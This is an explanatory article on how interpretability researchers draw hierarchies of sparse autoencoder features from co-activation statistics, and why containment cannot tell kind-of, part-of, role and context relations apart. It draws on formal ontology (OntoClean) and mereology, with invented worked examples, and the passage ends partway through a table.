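# Kind-of, part-of, role and context: telling apart the relations among learned features in neural networks

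## Learned features and how hierarchies are drawn from them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One common approach breaks them down into features, units that respond to a describable property of the input, such as French text or a turtle in a picture. A single network can yield thousands of features, too many to make sense of as a flat list, so researchers have begun to arrange them in hierarchies, with broad features at the top and narrower ones below.

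A link in such a hierarchy can stand for more than one relation. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) draw a hierarchy of features from an image model and give both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as examples of what may sit beneath "turtle". A leatherback is a kind of turtle, whereas a shell is part of one. Turtles lay eggs, so leatherbacks do too, but shells do not. A reader who wants to apply what is true of one feature's concept to those beneath it therefore has to know which relation each link stands for. Formal ontology, the study of the most general relations among things and concepts, distinguishes these two relations from each other and from two more: playing a role, as a goalkeeper does, and merely appearing in the same setting, as cows and fields do. Most feature hierarchies are based on counts of which features fire together, and it is far from obvious that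 such counts can distinguish the four relations.

### Internal activity, directions and features

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer represents it as a vector, an ordered list of numbers with a fixed length. Image models have a vector for the whole picture or for each small patch of it. In CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, the vector for an image can have 768 numbers, which makes it a point in a space with 768 axes.

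A feature's direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the network's internal activity. When the feature is active, it adds its direction, multiplied by an activation strength, to that activity. If a "boat" feature has direction *d* and is active with strength 3, it contributes 3*d*. In this picture, the activity at any moment is roughly the sum of a few such contributions. The idea that concepts correspond to directions that add up in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is still unproven.

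Many of the network's hidden units, or neurons, respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A neuron in the image model Inception v1, for instance, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) gave this usual reason for not trying to say what each neuron detects from its single activation, though that would be simpler. Researchers therefore began to train a second network whose units, they hoped, would each have one meaning.

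### The standard sparse autoencoder

That second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse one must do so with only a few features active at a time, chosen from a dictionary that usually has more features than the input has numbers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the standard version as

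$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \text{ReLU}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here *x* is the network's internal activity. The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, computes one score per feature. ReLU sets every negative score to zero, and what survives is the list of activation strengths, *a*. Each column of the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, is one feature's direction, so the decoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their strengths to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The *b* terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the loss small:

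$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the activation strengths, a penalty that pushes most features to zero on most inputs.

In a toy example, the activity has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors and adds an offset of −0.1 to each feature's score. All other offsets are zero. For the activity *x* = (2.0, 0.5), the scores are 1.9, 0.4 and −1.7, and ReLU sets the last to zero. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 0.4), which is off by 0.1 on each axis, so the squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.23 and the total loss is 0.25.

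A popular variant, Top-K, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* highest scores. With *k* = 1, the toy dictionary would keep the 1.9 and discard the 0.4, even though 0.4 is a positive score. Zhang and colleagues use the term rank interference for cases where a feature is inactive on an input because other features scored higher. This matters for hierarchies because, when many features score high on an input, a broad feature can go uncounted there only because others outranked it.

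Real dictionaries are much larger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) used about 6,144 features for CLIP's 768 numbers and kept at most 64 active per image. Training does not name the features, so researchers name them afterwards, usually by looking for what the inputs that activate a feature most strongly have in common.

### From activations to a graph

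The standard training also leaves the features unordered. To get a hierarchy, researchers run the dictionary over a large body of inputs and count how often features are active together. Similar methods predate SAEs. *Deriving concept hierarchies from text* (Sanderson and Croft, 1999) arranged words and phrases from a set of documents by a type of co-occurrence called "subsumption", a name still shared with the kind-of relation in logic.

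The first step is to decide when a feature counts as active. Grandien and colleagues take any strength above zero. Each feature then becomes a column of ones and zeros, one entry per input. For each pair of features the researcher counts the inputs on which the candidate parent is active ($n_p$), those on which the candidate child is active ($n_c$), and those on which both are ($n_{pc}$), out of *N* inputs in all. Three ratios follow:

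$$\text{containment} = P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active}) = \frac{n_{pc}}{n_c}$$

$$\text{reverse containment} = P(\text{child active} \mid \text{parent active}) = \frac{n_{pc}}{n_p}$$

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{containment}}{n_p / N}$$

Containment has several names in the literature, including "activation coverage" and "activation implication". Lift is a standard measure in shopping-basket analysis, where analysts use it to test whether people who buy milk also buy bread more often than other shoppers do. According to *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (2025), a lift of 1.0 means that the two items occur independently, and a higher value means that they occur together more often than expected by chance.

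Suppose a dictionary runs over 10,000 passages of text and produces these (invented) counts:

| Parent | Child | Parent active | Child active | Both | Containment | Reverse containment | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | sailing boat | 500 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 19 |
| boat | keel | 500 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 19 |
| a feature that is nearly always on | sailing boat | 9,200 | 100 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

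The next step keeps every pair whose containment reaches a cut-off. At 0.9, the value Grandien and colleagues chose, all three rows become edges. Reverse containment determines the direction of each edge. "Boat" fires on 95 per cent of the "sailing boat" passages, but "sailing boat" fires on only 19 per cent of the "boat" passages, so "boat" is the parent. If both figures were above the cut-off, the two features would fire on nearly the same inputs, and there would be no basis for making either one the parent.

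Lift identifies the bottom row. A feature that is active on 92 per cent of passages will be active on about 92 per cent of the "sailing boat" passages too, whatever it stands for, so its lift is about 1. Lift and containment cannot distinguish the first two rows, because a kind of boat and a part of a boat have the same score on both measures.

Finally, Grandien and colleagues prune the graph. They discard features that fire on fewer than 20 of their 500,000 images, since a ratio over so few cases is unreliable. They also drop small isolated fragments of the graph and any feature whose children make up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary, because such features are often noisy and always active. Then they apply a transitive reduction, which removes redundant edges. If the graph already has a path from "animal" to "fish" to "trout", they delete the direct edge from "animal" to "trout".

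The reduction makes a graph easier to read, but it can lead readers to assume that each feature is contained in every feature above it on a path. When the cut-off is below 1, containment is not transitive. Suppose "fish" fires on 90 per cent of the "trout" inputs and "animal" fires on 90 per cent of the "fish" inputs. The "trout" inputs on which "fish" fires may all be among the 10 per cent of "fish" inputs on which "animal" does not fire. If "animal" does not fire on the remaining "trout" inputs either, "trout" and "animal" never fire together. Ruling this out requires comparing those two features directly.

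Using this procedure on an ordinary Top-K dictionary for CLIP, Grandien and colleagues obtained a graph of about 2,100 features and 3,000 edges, which left out roughly two thirds of the dictionary. Most of the graph was shallow, with parents that had one layer of children. The totals barely changed when the researchers retrained the dictionary from three random starting points. This suggests that the graph's size is stable, but it does not establish that the same edges appeared each time.

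### Choices that change the graph

The threshold for counting a feature as "active" affects which edges appear in the hierarchy. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a feature in the language model GPT-2 small that fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Counting any strength above zero as active, they found three features with high containment in it. Two were sensible refinements. The third fired on political words like "Republican" and "Democrat", and it had perfect containment only because the time feature was faintly active on those words too. A higher threshold for the parent would remove such an edge but could also remove real ones.

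*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) handles activation strength differently, by giving each feature its own threshold. Wittenmayer and colleagues weight each joint activation by how strongly the child fires, which stops the child's weakest activations from dominating the ratio. The weight depends only on the child, so a weakly active parent still counts in full once it clears the threshold.

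Whether a graph links two features can depend solely on the unit used to count their co-occurrences. Wittenmayer and colleagues count by image patch because, over whole images, "field" and "cow" would look related simply from appearing in the same photographs. The same problem arises in text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* records which features are present in each sentence of a textbook, then aggregates those records by paragraph, subchapter and chapter. A "keel" feature and a "boat" feature might never fire on the same word yet share almost every chapter. Enlarging the unit can only add to the places where a given pair co-occurs, so a graph built on chapters will tend to link features that share a topic, even when a graph built on tokens would not.

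The cut-off mostly affects the size of the graph. When Grandien and colleagues varied it, the graph shrank noticeably at very high values, but the ranking of the autoencoders they compared stayed much the same. A single cut-off is also crude for rare features, because one image can change the result. A child feature that fires on 20 images meets a cut-off of 0.9 if the parent also fires on 18 of them, but not if it fires on 17.

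Methods also differ in the statistic they use. Earlier work often used symmetric measures, which give a pair of features a single score with no direction. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists several, including the Jaccard similarity, which divides the joint count by the number of inputs on which either feature fires. For "boat" and "sailing boat" that gives 95/505, or 0.19, even though the pair's containment is 0.95. Such measures suit clusters better than hierarchies. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) normalised co-occurrence by how often features fire and kept the significant links, to find "feature families" in which the children all occur with the parent but rarely with one another. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) tests a whole set of candidate parents together instead of testing pairs, so a child can have more than one parent.

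Adding a minimum lift to the recipe does not fully solve the problem of always-on features. Cao and colleagues describe a feature that fires on 20 per cent of tokens, has no meaning that they could find, and has perfect containment over most of the narrower features they could interpret. Its lift over each of those is 1/0.2, or 5, well above the value of 1 expected under independence. Lift can never exceed one divided by the parent's base rate, so a minimum strict enough to exclude this feature would also exclude a genuine "living thing" feature that fired equally often. Lift also cannot supply the direction of an edge, because swapping parent and child leaves it unchanged.

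### Objects, concepts and features

The word "trout" can refer to the animals in a river, to the concept those animals fall under, or to a feature in a network that someone has labelled "trout". Different relations hold in each case. Objects can be parts of other objects, as a fin is part of a trout. Concepts can fall under broader concepts, as *trout* falls under *fish* because anything that is a trout must be a fish. The "trout" feature is a direction together with a rule for when it fires, and it is not a kind of fish. It is related to the "fish" feature by the angle between their directions, the overlap between the inputs that activate them, or the effect of one on the other inside the network.

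Researchers often treat the last two as the same for convenience. Grandien and colleagues assume a mapping from learned features to concepts and then drop the difference from their notation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Position*, which argues for stricter causal standards in interpretability. They define a feature simply as a subspace of the network's internal representation, and say that whether it means anything is an empirical question that needs further evidence. They regard a trained SAE as giving one sparse description of the activity, and other descriptions may do as well.

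Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples. A feature has learned a concept to the extent that the inputs it fires on match those people would pick out. This definition makes mismatches measurable and allows for a unit that fires on both tigers and cars. The sets can then be ordered by inclusion, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the resulting hierarchy reflects the geometry of activation and not necessarily human meaning.

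Another reason for caution is that containment compares sets of inputs, not the objects they show. No keel is a boat, but nearly every photograph that shows a keel also shows a boat. Containment can therefore be close to 1 even when the two sets of objects do not overlap at all.

Two concepts can have a kind-of relation without their features being linked. Every trout is a fish, but a "trout" feature may fire on inputs where the "fish" feature does not, as happens in feature absorption. Features can also be linked when their concepts are not, as with the political words under the time feature.

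The same question arises when researchers study neurons directly, without a learned dictionary. Some have gone back to doing so since October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job after all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata describes one neuron that covers many kinds of car, and another that fires for Donald Trump and, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people related to him. The kind-of relation links a hatchback to cars, but neither it nor the part-of relation links a MAGA hat to Trump.

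## Kind-of: when one concept falls under another

A hatchback is a kind of car because nothing could be a hatchback without being a car. Logicians call this relation subsumption: the broader concept, *car*, subsumes the narrower one, *hatchback*. Two computer scientists, Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty, in *An Overview of OntoClean*, define it by way of possible states of affairs. A concept P subsumes a concept C if, in every possible state of affairs, everything that is C is also P:

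$$\Box\,\forall x\,\bigl(C(x) \rightarrow P(x)\bigr)$$

The box means "necessarily", and it separates subsumption from inclusion that merely happens to hold. Every coin in somebody's pocket may be silver, but a copper coin dropped into the pocket would stay copper, so *coin in that pocket* is not a kind of *silver thing*. An inclusion can be accidental even if it never fails. Guarino and Welty (2002), in *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean*, give the example of a sponge that is hard for as long as it exists but could have been soft, so hardness is not essential to it. Counting co-activations over a set of inputs records only what happened, so it does not test whether the inclusion is necessary.

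English uses "is a" for other relations too. "Fido is a dog" relates an individual to a concept, a relation usually called instance-of. If a trout is a fish and a fish is an animal, then a trout is an animal. Instance-of does not chain this way, since Fido is a dog and the dog is a species, but Fido is not a species. Guarino and Welty explain that the instances of *species* are themselves concepts, so *human* is an instance of *species*, not a kind of species.

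A shared word is not evidence of a kind-of link either. In *Some Ontological Principles for Designing Upper Level Lexical Resources*, Guarino (1998) compares how two collections of concepts treat "window". WordNet, a database of English words, lists it once under "opening" and once under "panel". Mikrokosmos, a collection built for language processing, has a single concept that is both an artifact and a place. Guarino doubts that anything is both a panel and an opening, and recommends two separate concepts with some other link between them. A feature labelled "window" could combine the two senses in the same way.

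### Inheritance and its exceptions

Subsumption is transitive. If every trout must be a fish and every fish must be an animal, then every trout must be an animal. Containment below 1 does not chain this way, so the first and last concepts have to be compared directly. Subsumption between distinct kinds is also asymmetric; for example, some fish are not trout. If two concepts subsumed each other, they would cover the same things in every possible case, as "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" do, and a taxonomy would need only one node for both. A concept can have several parents, so a kind-of hierarchy need not be a tree. Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, gives the example of *woman*, which falls under both *human* and *female*.

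Kind-of relations are useful in practice because they allow inheritance. If every animal must eat, so must every fish and every trout, and someone building a database needs to record the fact only once. But only properties of the individual members are inherited. The fact that fish come in tens of thousands of species describes the class as a whole, so it does not carry over to trout. Weida describes a commercial system, KEE, that stored facts about members, such as each elephant's age, separately from facts about the class, such as which elephant is oldest.

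Penguins are the usual example of an exception, because they are birds but do not fly. In the systems that Weida surveys, everything in a concept's definition applies without exception to the concepts beneath it, so "flies" cannot be part of the definition of *bird*. Other systems treat flying as a default, which holds for a bird unless more specific information, such as that it is a penguin, overrides it. Defaults are useful, but if every property of a parent concept could be overridden, falling under that parent would guarantee nothing about the child.

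On either approach, penguins are still birds, because an animal does not have to fly to be a bird. They are a counterexample only to "all birds fly". Similarly, if a test finds that a network does not extend some property of birds to penguins, this does not show that the network lacks the kind-of link, since the property may be merely typical of birds.

### How one link came to mean many things

Researchers in artificial intelligence have confused these relations before. From the late 1960s they stored knowledge in semantic networks, graphs whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links stand for relations between them. Guarino (2009), in *The Ontological Level*, recalls an early complaint by William Woods in "What's in a Link?" (1975). A node for John could have one link for his height, six feet, and another for the fact that he hit Mary, but nothing in the notation showed that the first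 was a measurement and the second an event.

Ronald Brachman took up the link that mattered most, usually labelled "is-a". Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the common interpretations of it. Weida's summary has four for links between two general concepts:

- Subset: the set of Asian elephants lies inside the set of elephants.
- Generalisation: for any *x*, if *x* is an Asian elephant, then *x* is an elephant.
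- A kind of: the same rule, but only for genuine kinds and not for arbitrary conditions.
- Conceptual containment: the broader concept is part of what the narrower one means, as being a triangle means being a polygon with three sides.

Researchers also used is-a to link an individual such as Clyde to *elephant*. The nodes were ambiguous too. Weida lists eleven readings of a node labelled "elephant", including the set of all elephants, a representative elephant and the mental idea of one.

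The four readings of the link differ greatly for feature hierarchies, although Weida thought they differed in nuance more than in substance. Counting can confirm that one concept is a subset of another for a given set of inputs, but not that one is part of the other's meaning. Brachman proposed breaking is-a down into its components and building future representation languages from those.

Fifteen years later, Guarino found the same problem in several large concept hierarchies and called it "ISA overloading", meaning that builders used one link for several different relations. The window example illustrates one of five types of fault. WordNet also classified an association as a kind of group, although an association is more than its members, and a place as a kind of physical object, although nobody can touch a place. It put *apple* under both *fruit* and *food*, but Guarino argued that an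 apple is necessarily a fruit and only possibly food. In the fifth type, some builders turned every property into a parent concept, which made it hard to pick out the nodes that organised the hierarchy.

Kaplan and Schubert (2001) point out in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet* that WordNet's builders did not design its hierarchy of words for use as a hierarchy of types, so they are not entirely to blame for the errors that result from using it as one. Feature graphs are easy to misuse in a similar way, because a graph that summarises co-activation looks just like a taxonomy.

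### OntoClean

Guarino and Welty introduced OntoClean in 2000 as a method for finding such faults. A modeller labels each concept with a few metaproperties, which are properties of the concept itself and not of the things that fall under it. These labels limit which concepts can subsume which others.

A concept is rigid if whatever falls under it must do so for as long as it exists. *Person* is usually considered rigid. *Student* is anti-rigid, because every student could stop being one and still exist. *Hard* is in between, since hammers have to be hard but sponges do not. Many anti-rigid concepts, including *student*, are roles, which apply to a thing only through its relation to something else.

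An identity criterion determines when two things are the same. Guarino and Welty describe a real proposal to make *time interval* a kind of *time duration*. All one-hour durations are the same duration, but one to two o'clock next Tuesday and two to three o'clock next Wednesday are different intervals. If intervals were durations, these two would be both the same thing and different things. An interval *has* a duration, which is a different relation from being a kind of duration.

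Unity concerns what makes a thing's parts a whole. The Atlantic is a whole, but an amount of water is not, because it can scatter or mix with other water and has no clear boundary. *Ocean* is therefore not a kind of *water*, even though oceans consist of water. Guarino and Welty say that *amount of water* has anti-unity, meaning that none of its instances has to be a whole.

Dependence applies to concepts that require something else to exist. Nobody is a father without a child.

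Suppose that P subsumes C. The labels must then satisfy these constraints:

- If P is anti-rigid, C must be anti-rigid.
- If P carries an identity criterion, C must carry the same one.
- If P carries a criterion of unity, C must carry the same one.
- If P has anti-unity, C must have it too.
- If P is dependent, C must be dependent.

The rigidity constraint follows from the definitions. Suppose *student* subsumed *person*, so that every person would have to be a student. Take anyone who is now a student. Because *student* is anti-rigid, that individual could exist without being a student. Because *person* is rigid, the individual would still be a person in that case, and so would also have to be a student, which is a contradiction. The other direction leads to no such contradiction, so *person* can subsume *student*.

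The modeller chooses the labels. Having a brain is essential to humans, but a scarecrow in *The Wizard of Oz* can do without one, so the property is not rigid in that world. Guarino and Welty insist that OntoClean only works out the consequences of the modeller's decisions and does not tell people what a concept is really like.

Some of those consequences are disputed. Guarino holds that *person* should not fall under *physical object*, because a living being and its body persist under different conditions. On this view, an animal is three individuals in the same place: an agent, an organism and a piece of matter. Someone who thinks these are three descriptions of one thing can reject the identity criteria and keep *person* under *physical object*.

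### Repairing a faulty taxonomy

A hypothetical scrapyard database has five links, all labelled "is a kind of". Four of them are faulty, and they follow patterns that Guarino and Welty describe.

| Narrower concept | Broader concept | What OntoClean finds | Correct relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| hatchback | car | no conflict | kind-of |
| engine | car | different essential properties | part-of |
| engine | car part | a rigid concept under an anti-rigid one | an engine can play the role of car part |
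| car | amount of steel | wholes under a concept with anti-unity | made-of |
| hatchback | body style | different identity criteria | instance-of |

*Engine* and *car* are both rigid concepts, so rigidity does not rule out placing *engine* under *car*. Their essential properties do, because a car must be able to accommodate people, and if engines were cars, they would have to accommodate people too. What an engine must be able to do is generate a rotational force. The same goes for *keel* and *boat*, so checking for rigidity alone would miss parts placed under their wholes, the error that matters most for feature hierarchies.

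Modellers often try to get round this by inventing a concept such as *car part* and putting *engine* beneath it. But if a mechanic moves an engine from a car to a boat, it stops being a car part and becomes a boat part, but it is still an engine. The modeller usually wants to record that any part of a car is an engine, a wheel, a seat and so on, which does not imply that all engines are car parts.

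The link from *car* to *amount of steel* fails on identity as well as unity. A car with a new door is the same car but a different amount of steel. Two hatchbacks are two cars but share a single body style, so neither car can be that style. The concept *hatchback*, rather than any individual car, is an instance of *body style*, just as *human* is an instance of *species*.

In the repaired taxonomy, *hatchback* stays under *car*, while *car* and *engine* are both placed directly under a broader concept, such as *machine*. The other four links were true but mislabeled as kind-of, so they stay in the database, labeled with the correct relations. When a search finds something true of every car, the result now applies to hatchbacks but not to engines.

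OntoClean still allows links that few people would call kind-of links. Every large rock must be a rock, so *rock* subsumes *large rock* just as it subsumes *sedimentary rock*. Guarino takes this example from KRYPTON, a 1980s system. Asked "How many rock kinds are there?", people who remember their school geology would answer three: igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. KRYPTON's designers warned that the question was dangerous because each new adjective adds more kinds.

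Rigidity partly explains the difference. Someone can chip away at a large rock until it is no longer large and still have the same rock, so *large rock* is not a rigid concept. It would not be in what Guarino and Welty call the backbone of a taxonomy, which consists of the rigid concepts and the links between them. Large rocks still inherit everything that is necessarily true of rocks, so subsumption alone is enough for drawing inferences, but not for counting the kinds of thing that a network distinguishes.

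### What a kind-of link predicts for two features

Suppose a network has one feature whose content is *trout* and another whose content is *fish*. If the first is a kind of the second, every input that shows a trout also shows a fish, including inputs the researcher has never collected and inputs designed to break the link. Containment should therefore stay high when the dataset changes from pictures of rivers to pictures of fishmongers' counters. A part, by contrast, can appear without its whole, as when a photograph shows a keel in a workshop with no boat around it. The kind-of link also predicts that some inputs will show a fish but no trout. If the network uses the link, it should apply to trout whatever it treats as true of all fish.

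These predictions assume that each feature fires exactly when its content is present, which real features often fail to do. In absorption, the narrower feature fires in place of the broader one in some cases, which lowers containment without refuting the kind-of link. The definition also doesn't specify how the two features' directions should be related. Any claim about that is a separate hypothesis, which researchers test with geometric evidence.

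Before applying the definition to a pair of features, a researcher also has to settle what each one stands for. *Large rock* adds a property to *rock*, but *toy gun* takes one away from *gun*. If a gun is a weapon that fires projectiles, an ordinary toy gun is not a kind of gun. If *gun* means anything shaped like a gun, it is. A "gun" feature in an image model may well fire on both toys and weapons because they look alike, and its containment over a "toy gun" feature would then be close to 1. That value would fit either a feature for the shape or a feature for the weapon that wrongly fires on toys.

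The tomato is a different problem, because "fruit" and "vegetable" belong to two different classifications. Botanists define a fruit as the part of a plant that develops from the flower and holds the seeds, which includes every tomato. Cooks classify plants by how people eat them, and count tomatoes as vegetables. A tomato can be both, because the cook's *vegetable* does not exclude the botanist's *fruit*.

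It is less clear whether a tomato is a *kind* of vegetable. If a vegetable is a plant part that people use in savoury dishes, a tomato that rots on the vine never becomes one, and *vegetable* resembles *food* in Guarino's apple example. If a vegetable is a plant part *suitable* for savoury dishes, the tomato on the vine qualifies too, and it is much easier to defend calling a tomato a kind of vegetable. A "vegetable" feature could match either definition, or just reflect the words that appear near "tomato" in recipes.

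### Graded concepts

Many psychologists would object that human concepts do not have such sharp boundaries. In experiments in the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people consider a robin a much better example of a bird than a penguin. In 1982, James Hampton reported that people agreed that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but denied that car seats are furniture. If everyday categories are not transitive, a definition that makes them transitive may describe something that neither people nor networks trained on their writing have.

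A graded definition has the same difficulty. Under this definition, C is a kind of P if everything belongs to P at least as much as it belongs to C. Hampton's car seat is a counterexample here too, because people consider it more of a chair than a piece of furniture.

A better reply distinguishes typicality from membership. In a 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman, people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although they knew that a number is either odd or not. Ratings of typicality therefore do not show that membership comes in degrees. The problem with the car seat example is different, because the meaning of "chair" changes partway through. Car seats are chairs if the word covers anything built for one person to sit on, but then some chairs are not furniture. If it covers only household chairs, they are all furniture, but car seats are not chairs.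 "Chairs are furniture" sounds true in the way "birds fly" does, as a generalisation that allows exceptions.

This reply defends the definition but does not show that networks fit it. A network trained on human writing may well have learned the shifting use of "chair". If its "chair" feature fires on car seats and its "furniture" feature does not, and absorption does not explain the difference, then the first feature's concept is not a kind of the second's, even though most people would agree that chairs are furniture.

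## Part-of: when one thing belongs to a larger whole

The repaired scrapyard taxonomy took *engine* out from under *car* and joined the two with a part-of link instead. The formal theory of that link is mereology, the study of parts and wholes. With *x* ≤ *y* for "*x* is part of *y*", it starts from three axioms:

- Reflexivity: *x* ≤ *x*. Everything is part of itself.
- Antisymmetry: if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x*, then *x* = *y*. Two different things cannot be parts of each other.
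- Transitivity: if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*.

Reflexivity is a convenience, like the "or equal to" in "less than or equal to". In everyday use, "part" means *proper part*, written *x* < *y*, where *x* is part of *y* but not the whole of it.

These axioms hold for many things besides parts. Whole numbers satisfy them when ordered by size. They would also permit a boat whose only proper part was its keel, which makes no sense, because something must make up the rest of the boat. A fourth axiom, supplementation, adds the missing requirement:

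$$x < y \;\rightarrow\; \exists z\,\bigl(z \le y \,\wedge\, \neg\exists w\,(w \le z \wedge w \le x)\bigr)$$

If the keel is a proper part of the boat, the boat must also have a part, such as the mast, that has no parts in common with the keel. Some philosophers accept a stronger version of this principle, which implies that two composite things with the same proper parts are the same thing. This is harder to accept for a car and the metal and plastic it is made of, because crushing the car would destroy it but not the materials.

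None of these axioms distinguishes parts from kinds. Subsumption also satisfies the first three, provided that concepts which subsume each other share a node. Supplementation has a counterpart among kinds, since not all fish are trout and the remaining fish form a class with no trout in it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Parts of Classes* (1991) that the subclasses of a class are literally its parts. A feature graph can therefore satisfy every axiom above whether it is a hierarchy of kinds, of parts or of both.

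### Six everyday varieties

The English word "part" covers several relations. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) distinguish six, based on whether the part's position depends on its function, whether the part is the same kind of thing as the whole, and whether it can in principle be separated from the whole.

| Variety | Example | Position depends on function | Same kind of thing as the whole | Separable |
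|---|---|---|---|---|
| component of an object | handle, cup | yes | no | yes |
| member of a collection | tree, forest | no | no | yes |
| portion of a mass | slice, pie | no | yes | yes |
| stuff of an object | steel, bicycle | no | no | no |
| feature (a step or phase) of an activity | paying, shopping | yes | no | no |
| place in an area | the Everglades, Florida | no | yes | no |

They treat these as different relations mainly because one thing can enter into several of them at once, and each relation fits a different question. A bicycle has wheels and is partly aluminium, but you would answer "What are its parts?" with the wheels and "What is it made of?" with the aluminium. Substituting other words also helps tell the relations apart. "Some of my orange" means much the same as "part of my orange", but nobody would call an engine "some of the car".

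A component also differs from a piece. Winston and colleagues borrow an example from the linguist D. A. Cruse, in which someone cuts up a typewriter with a hacksaw. The resulting pieces have arbitrary edges and no function. Image models that process a picture in small square patches cut up objects in much the same way, so a patch may show half a wheel and some road.

Portions are hard to classify when sorting hierarchy edges into kinds and parts. Every slice of pie is pie, and it is also part of a pie. An edge from "pie" down to "slice of pie" could therefore correctly express both relations, although "pie" refers to a type of food in the first and a particular object in the second.

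The number of types is not fixed at six. In *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations*, Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988) asked people to sort examples and name each relation with a word such as "component" or "portion". They found three major types: part-whole (cup and handle), stuff (cup and china) and phase (growing up and adolescence).

### Why a musician's arm is not part of the orchestra

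If the carburettor is part of the engine and the engine is part of the car, the carburettor is part of the car. In other cases, a part of a part does not seem to be part of the whole. A puzzle in LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations*, a section of an ontology textbook, concerns musicians' hands. A hand is part of a musician and the musician is part of an orchestra, yet the hand is not part of the orchestra.

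Winston and colleagues, who use the example of a professor's arm and a philosophy department, attribute the failure to a change in the meaning of "part" halfway through the argument. The arm is a component of the musician, but the musician is a member of the orchestra. The meaning of "chair" changed in the same way in the argument about car seats. They hold that each variety of part-of relation is transitive by itself and that no chain mixing two varieties is valid, and they give an example for each of the fifteen possible pairs.

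Neither half of that claim looks quite right. Membership can fail to chain even by itself, since a player can belong to a club and the club to a league that has only clubs as members. And some of the mixed chains seem fine. A shard of a car's windscreen was surely part of the car in the axioms' plain sense of "part", because whatever lies within the windscreen lies within the car. Winston and colleagues deny that the shard was part of the car, but it only fails to follow that the shard was a *component* of the car. Plain parthood can be transitive even if narrower relations, which add a condition about function or membership, are not.

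In 2008, Maria Keet and Alessandro Artale based a taxonomy on a similar distinction, and the LibreTexts section draws on their taxonomy. One branch contains properly mereological relations, which are transitive, such as being a structural part of an object or a stage of a process. The other contains relations that people also express with "part of" but that need not be transitive, such as being a member of a group, being the material of an object or taking part in an event. Keet and Artale also limit which categories of thing each relation can link. The slow movement is a stage of a concert because both are events, whereas a violinist only takes part in the concert.

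Chains that combine part-of with other relations can still support a conclusion that uses the weaker relation. Winston and colleagues rank kind-of above part-of, and part-of above location. Wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, so wings are parts of creatures, though they are not creatures. A wheel is part of a bicycle and the bicycle is in the garage, so the wheel is in the garage but not part of it.

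A single part-of edge in a feature hierarchy is enough to interrupt inheritance along a path. If "keel" sits below "boat" as a part, and "boat" sits below "vehicle" as a kind, a reader can conclude that keels are parts of vehicles, but not that keels have the properties all vehicles share.

### Parts compared with kinds

A wheel is part of a car, as a keel is part of a boat. But a wheel is not a car, it need not have the properties that all cars share, and it can appear without a car, for instance in a tyre shop.

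Some properties pass from a whole to its parts. If a car is in Norway, so are its wheels, as long as they are attached. A network that extends a fact about cars to wheels may therefore not be treating wheels as cars. A test of inheritance has to use a property that parts do not normally share with their wholes, such as seating passengers.

Kind-of and part-of also differ in logical form. "Trout are fish" means that every trout is a fish. "Wheels are parts of cars" has two possible readings, and neither implies the other. It could mean that every wheel is part of some car, which is false, or that every car has a wheel as a part, which is true of any complete car.

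A part is mandatory for a kind of whole if every complete example must have one, and otherwise it is optional. In Winston and colleagues' examples, a hand without a finger is defective, while a kitchen without a refrigerator may be inconvenient but isn't defective. The whole can also be optional for the part, since many refrigerators are in shops and garages.

One might expect this distinction to determine which of two features a co-activation graph places above the other. It doesn't. Suppose each feature fires exactly when a photograph shows its content, and that 1,000 out of 10,000 photographs show a car. With the cut-off of 0.9 that Grandien and colleagues used, invented counts for four car parts could give these results:

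| Part | Status | Photos showing the part | Photos showing both | Containment of the part in "car" | Containment of "car" in the part | Resulting edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | mandatory | 2,500 | 950 | 0.38 | 0.95 | "wheel" above "car" |
| engine | mandatory | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | none |
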